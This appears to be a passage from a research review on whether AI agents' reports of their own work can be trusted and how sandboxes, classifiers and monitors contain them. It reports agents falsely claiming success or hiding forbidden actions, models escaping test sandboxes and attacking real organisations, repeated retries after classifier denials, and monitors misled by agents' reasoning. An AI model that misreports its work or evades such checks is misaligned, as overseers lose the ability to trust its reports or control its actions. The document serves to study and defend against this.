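| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 75% | 54% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 52% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 65% | 51% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 67% | 50% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 82% | 48% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 95% | 42% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 85% | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 83% | 29% |
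| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 96% | 23% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 76% | 23% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 90% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (two tasks) | 0% | 85% | 0% |
| All runs | 32% | 80% | 37% |

Opus 5 was the most candid about its gaps, but Fable 5's no-gap reports were slightly more reliable because it finished more of its reviews. Across all runs, 32% were complete. Among runs whose reports admitted no gap, 37% were complete, so a no-gap report provides almost no information about completeness. The figures in the last column would be lower if some complete runs did mention a gap.

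### Reports from real coding sessions

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich analysed 5,851 recorded sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code, on their own projects. The median session contained 59 actions, and the median self-report made four claims about what the agent had done. On average, a report referred to about one action in eleven. When the researchers gave another language model only the report and asked it to reconstruct the types of action in the log, it recovered roughly a fifth of them.

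Short reports are not dishonest, since one that listed every action would be as long as the log. But reports leave out ten in eleven actions, and an action that crossed a bound may be among them. A report's length is of little help in detecting such an omission. In sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, reports omitted only about 1.6 percentage points more of the actions than in other sessions.

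The researchers also checked 99 claims against the logs by hand. One agent reported that all tests passed, but it had only searched the test files and never run them. Another reported pushing its changes to a remote server, but its log contained no such command. The researchers judged 36% of the 99 claims supported, while the language model they had used to check claims automatically rated 67% as supported. They had chosen the sample to cover all the model's verdicts, so neither figure estimates how often agents' claims are true. The gap suggests that a language model is lenient when checking another model's report, and the researchers drew no conclusions from the model's verdicts.

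Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also conclude that agents' reports drift back towards the plan when the agent abandons it. They took the share of reported steps that match the plan and subtracted the share that match the log, so a positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than the work. For example, suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests, but only reads and edits, and then reports all three steps. All three match the plan and two match the log, so the score is 1 − 2/3, or about 0.33. The median score was zero, but scores rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a rank correlation of 0.55.

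That conclusion is plausible, but the measure itself produces part of the correlation. The score can be positive only if the agent departs from the plan, because when the log contains every planned step in order, whatever the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log. The researchers controlled for the lengths of the three records, but that does not remove this effect. A safer conclusion is that agreement between a plan and a report is poor evidence of compliance, since the agent wrote both.

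### False reports after unauthorised actions

In 2026 OpenAI shelved a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, before its planned release. According to *The Agent Knew* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, October 2026), OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model fell short in staying within its authorisation and in how it reported back to users. The paper examines the two failures together in smaller open-weight models whose internal workings researchers can inspect.

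Each task comes in two versions that differ in a single fact, such as the status of a ticket or a line in a policy. That fact determines whether the agent is allowed to take a critical step, such as exporting data or granting someone access. The tools are simulated, and the test environment records whether the agent took the step. A language model then compares the agent's report with that record. The researchers checked cases where the model judged a report false and found that it was right about 90% of the time.

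| Model | Broke the rule after reading the deciding fact | False reports among those that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 | 13% | 5% |
| gpt-oss | 5% | 7% |
| Muse | 3% | 71% |
| Qwen3.8 | 2% | 46% |

The two models that broke the rules least often misreported their violations most often, so a good compliance record does not show that a model's reports are accurate.

In many of the false reports, the agent had taken the forbidden step, asked for permission as if it had not yet done so, and, when refused, reported that it had been unable to complete the task. In a set of 1,081 violations, 70% of the reports that followed such a late request were false, compared with 8% of the others. Much of that contrast comes from Muse, which made these requests often and misreported in about 70% of cases with or without one. Among violations by the same model on the same kind of task, false reports were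 2.8 times as likely after a late request, so these requests are still a useful warning sign. A log with reliable times would show that the agent took the step before asking.

The researchers also inserted the true activity log into the agent's context just before it wrote its report. Among reports that followed a late request, this lowered the share of false ones only from 0.80 to 0.71. The log probably helped so little because the deciding fact, the action and its result were already in the context. Fayyazi and colleagues therefore describe the reports as knowingly false.

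Information can be in a model's context without affecting what it writes, so the researchers also examined the numbers each network computes internally. A simple formula applied to these numbers just before the report predicted whether the report would be false. Given one false report and one honest one, it rated the false one as more likely to be false about 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The falsehood is therefore partly settled before the agent starts to write. But the prediction does not prove that the agent knows the report is false, and in runs where nobody had pressed the agent to hide its reasoning, a classifier trained on ordinary text did better than the formula (0.76 against 0.67). The formula was most useful when the instructions told the agent to keep permissions out of its reasoning, scoring 0.81 compared with 0.65 for a language model that read the chain of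 thought.

A separate test addressed more directly whether the models knowingly misreported. The researchers measured how often they could decode the deciding fact from a model's internal state at the moment it broke the rule. The rate was 0.94 for Muse, 0.81 for Qwen3.8, 0.69 for Gemma-4 and only 0.03 for gpt-oss. This is fairly good evidence that Muse and Qwen3.8 knowingly misreported and weak evidence that gpt-oss did, though the method may have failed to find the fact in gpt-oss. The same ranking predicted which models would benefit from a prompt that another team had designed to reduce false reports of success. The prompt helped Muse most and made gpt-oss worse, raising the share of its reports that claimed compliance from 16% to 42%.

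Fayyazi and colleagues also analysed published customer-service tests of four models: OpenAI's o4-mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 26% of the 227 cases where an agent made a change that broke company policy, it had first told the customer something false that made the change look permitted, such as that a booking was less than 24 hours old. No agent did this before any of the 667 permitted changes. The models date from 2025 and newer ones have long since replaced them, so the figures are weak evidence about current systems. Some of the false statements may also have been honest mistakes that led to the violation. An agent that misreads a booking date, for example, will misstate it and wrongly allow the change.

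### Error, omission and knowing falsehood

An agent's report can mislead in three ways. In an error, the agent is wrong about what it did, for example when it mistakes a search through the test files for a test run. In an omission, it leaves out something the reader needed. In a knowing falsehood, it contradicts what it had correctly registered.

Smyth and colleagues deliberately avoid the question of intent. An explicit overclaim contradicts text in the agent's own context, but an agent that has opened dozens of files could lose track of which ones it skipped. Most of the omissions Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found are ordinary summarising. Of the three studies, only Fayyazi and colleagues' offers real evidence that agents knowingly reported something false, and that evidence is stronger for some models than for others. Asking the agent what it believed would not settle whether it knew,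 as Anthropic learned when it relied on its models' stated beliefs about the hacking incidents.

The remedy depends on whether a misreport is an error, an omission or a knowing falsehood. A harness could prevent many errors by counting the files an agent has opened and showing it the total before it reports. A form with a compulsory field for unread files would make omissions harder. Neither is likely to stop a knowing falsehood, judging by how little the true log changed the agents' reports. Showing the reader the log works in all three cases, because the reader can compare it with the report without knowing why the two differ.

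### Training models to confess

The way developers train these models may partly explain why they overclaim. If a grader sees only a persuasive final report, an agent that admits a gap can score lower than one that hides it. Smyth and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it. They note that OpenAI blamed such grading for false claims by its earlier model o3, and responded by training on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions of failure. The three GPT-5.6 models came after that change and still gave misleading reports in 93.6% of their incomplete runs.

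OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a different approach, which the company calls an early proof of concept. According to *Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking to disclose, when asked, any instructions or policies it had broken in its last response. A separate language model graded this confession for accuracy alone. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* explains that a model that cheated could still earn the full reward for its confession by admitting it. In tests designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as impossible problems, the trained model was much more likely to confess than the ordinary one.

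Separating the two rewards is sensible, because an agent writing an ordinary report has to describe its work and win approval for it at the same time. Even imperfect confessions could help a great deal. Suppose confessions had exposed four in five of the 622 misleading reports in Smyth and colleagues' study and never wrongly flagged a complete run. When a report had no admitted gap and no confession, the work would then have been complete 75% of the time, up from 37%. The four-in-five rate is illustrative, as nobody has tried confession training on those tasks.

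A model can't confess a failure it is unaware of, so one that wrongly believes it read every file won't report the files it missed. The Center for AI Safety also warns that confessions may lose their value if developers use them to train away the bad behaviour they reveal. Punishing what a model confesses can make it behave better or make it stop confessing, and the developer may not be able to tell which.

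### Reports that point to their own evidence

A report can also be useful without being trustworthy, if it is easy to check. One agent in Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sample reported posting a review comment on a numbered change to the code, and a single command in its log confirmed this. Anyone could use the report to find that command and verify the claim in seconds, whereas reading the whole log would take much longer.

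Claims about outcomes need more care than claims about actions. For a claim such as "All tests pass", the relevant evidence is the command that ran the tests. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich propose that the software displaying a report should mark any outcome that no logged action verifies. Such a marker would have flagged the untested code in their sample without anyone judging the agent's honesty.

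### What makes a compliance claim auditable

To check a claim in this way, people must agree beforehand on what would count as evidence. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) calls a claim auditable when it specifies four things: the policy and its version, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict. The claim "Our agent is safe" is not auditable because it specifies none of these.

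Zhao works through an invented example in which a firm states that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The auditable version covers emails with attachments that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026. For each one, a signed-in person must have approved that recipient and that attachment in advance. Three records bear on the claim: the agent's log, the approvals stored by a separate authorisation server, and the mail gateway's list of deliveries. They lead to different verdicts in different cases:

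- For one email, all three records agree, so it met the policy.
- For another, the agent logged a confirmation in its own chat window, but the server's complete log holds no approval. This one email contradicts the claim for the whole month.
- For a third, the firm has lost the server's log for the hour in question. The verdict is "undecidable", and the auditor names the missing record.
- In a final case, the gateway shows four emails from the agent's account, while the agent's log shows three. The fourth stays undecidable until somebody establishes who sent it, because a person may have used the same account.

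One proven violation is enough to refute an agent's claim that it sent only approved emails, but supporting the claim requires evidence that no email is missing. Zhao proves that the agent's own log can never provide this. If the agent sends an unapproved email and leaves it out of the log, the log can be identical to one from a month in which it sent only approved emails, so no rule based only on the log can confirm the claim without risking a mistake. A digital signature doesn't help, because it protects only the entries the agent wrote.

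The auditor therefore has to check each logged action against an independent record to find invented actions, and check each action in that record against the agent's log to find omitted ones.

### Testing an independent record

Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this method on the harness's log, which the studies above treated as the true record. None of the 16 agent frameworks they examined keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. The usual safeguard is a hash chain, in which each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous one so that later edits can be detected. When the researchers made a harness leave out a reply or add a made-up sentence as it wrote its log, all 28 false logs passed the hash-chain check.

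Logs can also be incomplete when nobody tampers with them. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call at a time. If a model sends several at once, the harness rejects them and records neither the calls nor the rejection. For one model, 19 of 28 logs were missing calls that the model had made, and nothing in those logs indicated the omission.

Careful reading does not reliably reveal whether a log has been altered. Dai and colleagues made one careful change to each of 115 logs and asked three language models whether anyone had altered them. The model that best distinguished altered logs from originals flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals. Another flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority, caught 37% of the altered logs. The logs were still useful for identifying the fault an agent had been working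 on. The three models named it correctly in 74% to 91% of runs when given a log, compared with 17% or less when given only the finished code.

The researchers then kept a second record, outside the harness's control, of all traffic between the harness and the model and of every process started and file changed on the computer. They compared this record with the harness's log in both directions, using rules fixed before the runs. The comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs.

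In one experiment, a record of what the computer did was essential for detecting a false report of success. The harness changed a failed test result into a pass before the model saw it, and the model reported success based on the altered result. The log and the record of the model's messages both contained the false result. Only the exit code of the test process, a number that a program returns to show whether it succeeded, revealed the failure, and it did so in all 11 runs where the harness hid a failure. This is another example of the common-cause problem, because a record of what the model read and wrote cannot expose a false input that also misled the model.

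As stored, the second record took up almost three times as much space as the logs it was used to check. For a run's last command, it captured only the exit code, so a harness could falsify that command's output unnoticed. The method also depends on the honesty of whoever runs it, although the model's provider keeps its own copy of the traffic, and in this study the provider's copies of all 708 calls matched the record exactly. Like any log, the record can expose a breach only after the action has happened, unlike a check made before the action runs.

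### EU record-keeping duties

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. *Agentic process evidence* (2026) adds that Article 19 generally requires providers to keep these logs for at least six months. According to Zhao, the logging duty takes effect on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Many coding agents will fall outside both groups.

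Nannini, Smith and colleagues (2026) argue in *AI Agents Under EU Law* that a company cannot meet Article 12 by storing an agent's own account of its actions. The logs are meant to let someone trace what the system did and assess whether it complied. Agents have reported tasks as complete when the computer's state showed otherwise, so the logging system must verify that state independently.

The first half of this argument is convincing, because a summary that a model writes afterwards is hardly an automatic recording of events. The requirement for independent verification goes further than the wording of Article 12, which does not say who must write the log or what it must contain for an agent. *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings* (2026) argues more cautiously that a bare log may satisfy part of the recording duty. It finds a stronger basis for independent verification in Article 14,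 which requires that people can effectively oversee a high-risk system while it is in use. Nobody can show that they were able to oversee an agent's compliance with a rule from records that leave unclear whether the agent kept to it.

Technical standards may determine how much Article 12 requires. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) quotes the official request for these standards, which calls for record-keeping specifications covering every element of the article. The European logging standard was still awaiting approval in late September 2026. If it allows logs written only by the harness, a company could comply with records like SWE-agent's, in which tool calls were missing with no sign of the omission.

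## Sandboxes and action checks around AI agents

Preventing a breach, instead of finding it in a log afterwards, takes a component that each action must pass through before it has any effect. Computer security has had a standard for such components since 1972, when James P. Anderson described the *reference monitor* in a planning study for the US Air Force. The Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson assumed that some of them might write hostile programs. His reference monitor rules on every attempt by a program to use a file, a device or another program. It has to meet three requirements:

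- Every request must go through it, with no other route to the target.
- The programs it controls must be unable to change it or its rules.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

The third requirement supports the other two, because if a component is too complicated to examine, nobody can be sure it has no bypass. The simplex architecture keeps its backup controller simple for a similar reason.

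Developers use sandboxes and action checks to enforce limits on AI agents from outside. An action check approves or denies each action an agent proposes, such as a command or a payment, before it runs.

A sandbox can come fairly close to Anderson's standard. If it is configured correctly, the agent's programs can open files and connections only through it, and its rules may fit on a page. But the software that applies the rules is far larger. The Linux kernel, on which many sandboxes depend, has tens of millions of lines of code, any of which might contain a flaw. Running the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, helps by exposing less of that code to the agent.

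An action check meets all three requirements less well than a sandbox does. One approved command can start a program that takes hundreds of steps without further approval. The agent cannot edit the check's code, but it writes the commands, and often the explanations, that the check bases its decision on. If the check is a language model, people can measure how often it errs but cannot analyse it completely. Such a check can, however, weigh circumstances that no fixed rule mentions. Sandboxes and action checks work best together, because the sandbox still limits what a program does after the check has approved it.

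### Rules and judgements

A sandbox can enforce any bound that software can check from the request and a record of earlier requests. To enforce an address list, it compares the request's destination with the list. To enforce a spending cap, it keeps a running total and allows a payment only if the new total would stay within the cap.

A spending cap can fail when several agents share it. Suppose €40 remains and two agents each ask to spend €30 at the same moment. If the software reads the balance for both requests before deducting either payment, it approves both and the agents overspend by €20. To prevent this, the software has to read the balance and deduct the payment in a single step.

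| Bound | What the software compares | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Network access | Destination with a list of addresses | Whether this data should go there |
| File access | File location with the permitted folders | Whether the edit is a good one |
| Spending | Total so far plus the next payment with a cap | Whether the purchase makes sense |
| Approved emails | Recipient and attachment with a stored approval | Whether the approver understood the request |

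Such rules can also be too coarse. An allowlist that includes PyPI lets an agent install Python packages. Unless the rule distinguishes downloads from uploads, it also lets the agent publish its own packages, as Claude Mythos 5 did.

Authorisation is harder to reduce to a comparison. A security tester may scan a client's server with the same command that would be an attack on anyone else's, and the difference lies in a contract that the sandbox cannot access. When Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company, it took "reachable" to mean "authorised". A sandbox could have made the company unreachable but could not have corrected the model's reasoning.

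People can turn part of this judgement into rules in advance, for instance by listing the machines that an exercise covers. In cases they didn't foresee, someone or something has to decide while the agent is working, but a person who had to approve each of a thousand commands would soon stop reading them.

### Anthropic's test of its action classifier

Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" in which a classifier evaluates each proposed action that no explicit rule already allows. If the classifier denies an action, the agent receives the reason and can try something else. After three denials in a row, the software asks the user whether to approve the action.

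Auto mode was not running when Claude models attacked real organisations during hacking exercises. Anthropic later applied auto mode's classifier to the transcripts of three of the four incidents and replayed a limited number of runs from the points where the classifier would have intervened.

| Model | Actions denied | What the model did after a denial in replays |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 66% | Often tried a similar action, and met another denial |
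| Opus 4.7 | 55% | Generally dropped the attack but kept looking around |
| Internal research model | 7% | Rarely tried to continue the attack |

Anthropic suggests that the figure was low because the research model's run looked unusually like an ordinary capture-the-flag exercise, and because the classifier's instructions exempted the intended activities of such an exercise from blocking. The exemption is sensible, but to apply it the classifier had to identify which systems belonged to the exercise, and the agent had got this wrong. A list of the exercise's machines would have made this step unnecessary.

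The gap between 66% and 7% matters more than it may seem, because of the rule about three denials. If the classifier denied each action independently with probability *p*, the average number of actions before three denials in a row would be

(1/*p*³ − 1) / (1 − *p*).

This gives about 7 actions at 66%, 11 at 55% and 3,100 at 7%. Mythos 5's whole run had fewer than 1,900 actions. Real denials come in clusters, so the user would probably hear about the research model sooner than these figures suggest, though possibly after it had done the damage.

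High denial rates are encouraging only if the classifier approves most legitimate actions, and Anthropic does not report how often it wrongly denies them. Anthropic's separate cyber classifiers, which prevent customers from using Claude for hacking, show why that rate matters. They would have stopped all three runs within the first 7,000 tokens of instructions, before the models had acted, probably because the instructions described an offensive exercise. They would have stopped a harmless exercise just as quickly. When Anthropic scored the actions alone, each classifier still flagged over 40% of the turns in every transcript, including many from before the model had reached the internet.

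### Checks that rely on the agent's reasoning

Anthropic also tested a monitor that reviews transcripts afterwards. It flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when shown the model's reasoning, compared with about 50% when shown only the instructions, actions and results. The monitor accepted the model's claim that its environment was simulated.

An outside check is no longer independent if it relies on the system's own account. The monitor ran on separate software and used a different model, Claude Opus 4.8, but it took the most important fact, whether the target was real, from the agent it was checking. A sincere mistake in the agent's reasoning would therefore mislead the monitor as easily as deliberate deception. NASA gave Safeguard its own satellite receiver to avoid the same dependence in a drone's geofence.

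However, a monitor that can't see the agent's reasoning may miss some harm. In the research model's run, the monitor raised a flag only because the model had noticed the harm and written about it. The instructions, actions and results alone did not trigger a flag, perhaps because they gave little sign that anyone had been harmed. It might be better to run the monitor twice, with and without the reasoning, and investigate if either run raises a flag. The reasoning could then add a flag but not remove one raised without it, though the second run would produce false alarms of its own.

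### Failures of outside limits

Checks that don't rely on the agent's own account of its actions can still fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) analyses a July 2026 incident in which the company's models escaped from a sealed test environment through a previously unknown flaw and reached Hugging Face's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases, all with minimal real-world impact, in which Claude worked around restrictions on websites and in its own tools.

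The sandboxes failed Anderson's standard in different ways. The sandbox for the Claude models in the hacking exercises had an open route that bypassed it, which a simple connection test might have found. OpenAI's sandbox was meant to have no such route, and finding its flaw would have required a much deeper examination of the software.

In August Anthropic admitted that it had been relying largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment, and it has responded by adding more layers. It had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time, but it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards.

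### Verified offline environments

Anthropic now asks every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking to follow the same practices it follows itself. By default, the tests run in a hardened sandbox without internet access. The only outside connection leads to the model, and the keys for that connection stay outside the sandbox, where the agent cannot take them. Testers verify the configuration before every evaluation. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations after its October findings.

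Before an evaluation, testers should also have the model itself look for a way out of the sandbox. The model first examines the configuration, then tries to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox. Testers instruct it to stop and report if it succeeds. A few failed attempts are weak evidence that the sandbox is secure. If a model would escape in one run out of 500, twenty trial runs would miss the weakness 96% of the time, while an evaluation of 1,000 runs would have an 86% chance of at least one escape. Because an evaluation can involve hundreds or thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends extensive trials.

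Testers should also confirm that the task has a solution, because an agent whose target is offline tends to look elsewhere. They should phrase limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") rather than as claims about the environment ("You do not have internet access"). If the sandbox fails, such a claim becomes false and gives the agent grounds to think that whatever it reaches is simulated. An instruction still applies, so the agent is not permitted to continue.

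### Real-time blocking and human alerts

Anthropic has also built a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment, tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access. It blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. The main difference from auto mode is that auto mode lets the agent carry on. Mythos 5's repeated attempts after each denial are a good reason to end the task instead. The classifier also has a narrower job, because it only has to decide whether the agent is leaving the test environment, not whether an attack on a particular machine is part of the exercise.

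According to Anthropic, its new blocking monitors reliably catch the behaviour in the Claude incidents. This test is necessary but fairly easy, because the company built the monitors in response to those incidents and the next escape may look different.

The classifier needs to be modified for use in training. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for succeeding at a task, so if the classifier stops only the escapes it detects, the model may learn to escape undetected. Anthropic says it has adapted the classifier to avoid creating this incentive but does not explain how.

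OpenAI has made similar changes. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls Model Security With Sandboxing, 30-Minute Alerts, and Training Pauses* lists stricter isolation, continuous monitoring and a system that inspects tokens, the fragments of text a model processes. If the 30 minutes in the headline is how long it takes to notify a person, the alert can limit an incident but often cannot prevent it. The runs in the Claude incidents lasted between 10 and 34 hours. Depending on where in that range its run fell, Mythos 5 would have averaged between 28 and 94 actions per half hour. Within about 40 actions of reaching the internet, it had settled on its plan to upload malicious code. Blocking therefore has to be automatic. A person is more useful for deciding what to do next, such as whether to stop the other runs and whom to warn.

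### Operational design domains for cyber-defence agents

Most of these measures apply to tests. In deployment, an agent may need control over real systems, and a sealed sandbox would prevent it from doing its job. An agent that defends a company's network, for example, has to be able to disconnect an infected computer. If it is wrong about the infection, it may shut down a service that customers depend on.

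Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, propose to borrow the operational design domain (ODD) from driverless cars. The organisation that deploys the agent declares which combinations of four attributes it permits:

ODD ⊆ assets × times × data sensitivity × responses.

In their worked example, the agent may isolate a computer that is not part of a live service during normal supervised operation. It needs approval from two people to isolate a customer-facing service, and it may not revoke credentials across the whole organisation. If information about planned network changes is missing or out of date, the agent may only give advice. This rule resembles the fresh clearance that a robotaxi could need for each road.

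Software can check most of this without interpreting the agent's reasons, provided someone has labelled the assets and data correctly. But the proposal also allows the domain to expand in an emergency. If there is a serious sign of ransomware and the system's integrity has recently been verified, the agent may temporarily be allowed to isolate live services. This is useful because ransomware can spread quickly. However, if the warning comes only from the agent, a false alarm would both prompt the wrong action and expand the agent's permissions to allow it.

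Kang and colleagues assessed the framework on two invented scenarios, which they say does not measure performance in deployment. In one, an agent mistakes an approved bulk transfer of files for ransomware and cuts off a critical server. The declared domain had left out the period of the transfer, so an auditor can trace the error to that gap. This is useful after the event, but the scenario does not show how often organisations would leave such gaps.

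The scenario also suggests that labelling actions will take more judgement than the formula implies. Kang and colleagues class freezing a software account on a critical workload as a high-impact action, which requires prior authorisation and a later review. But when the agent in the scenario freezes such an account on a critical server, they treat the agent as operating at the lower level, which is reserved for actions that people can quickly reverse.

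The paper's most practical idea may be to measure human oversight by an intervention probability, the chance that a qualified person can override the agent within a set time. It is estimated from records such as how quickly staff acknowledge alerts. If staff responded in time to 180 of 200 test alerts, the estimate would be 90%. The probability could be much lower at night, or when an attack sets off dozens of alerts at once, so an organisation should test those conditions separately.

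### False alarms, lost work and less realistic tests

Anthropic uses neither auto mode nor its cyber classifiers in hacking evaluations because they flag too much. Those checks were therefore missing in a setting unusually likely to lead to attacks on outsiders. The omission is understandable, since a test can't measure how well a model hacks if a classifier stops the model at its first attempt.

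Even a low error rate can disrupt many long tasks. Suppose a check wrongly flags one legitimate action in 200 and a task takes 200 actions. If flags are independent, 63% of legitimate tasks will include at least one. In auto mode the agent can usually find another way, so a flag may cause only a short delay. If each flag ends the task, those 63% are never finished. To keep that share below 5%, the check could wrongly flag no more than about one action in 3,900. It therefore makes sense to deny a doubtful action but end the task only on strong evidence, such as a connection to the internet from a sandbox that should have none.

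People who review the alarms make mistakes too. Anthropic found that its reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, so the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. People also cannot review every transcript by hand at the scale of Anthropic's search, which covered 481 million. A first pass for signs of internet access narrowed these to 9.2 million, which a Claude model then reviewed. Internet access is usually innocent, so a transcript flagged for it was not necessarily a false alarm about harm, but the search still depended on one Claude model's judgement of what others had done.

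Tighter limits also delay other work. Anthropic paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold. In August, many of OpenAI's research projects on hacking and on its then unreleased model Astra were still waiting to meet a stricter security standard. Much of this delay comes from one-time repairs to environments that should have been secure already. Even after those repairs, an agent without internet access cannot look up documentation or install a package that nobody thought to provide.

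Sealed tests are also less realistic. Anthropic reports that the UK's AI Security Institute no longer gives models internet access by default in its hacking tests. The institute's tests of Mythos 5 provided some of the best evidence of how the model treats strangers on the real internet, but those strangers had not agreed to take part. An offline replica avoids involving strangers, but a model may more easily detect that it is a test and behave differently.

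For evaluations that need the internet, Anthropic plans to work with the testers to establish whether they can reliably detect and halt a run that exceeds its declared scope. This will be harder than guarding a sealed sandbox, where any outside connection is a violation. On the open internet, the monitor has to distinguish the connections that belong to the task from those that don't. A classifier that had to make a similar distinction denied only 7% of the research model's actions.
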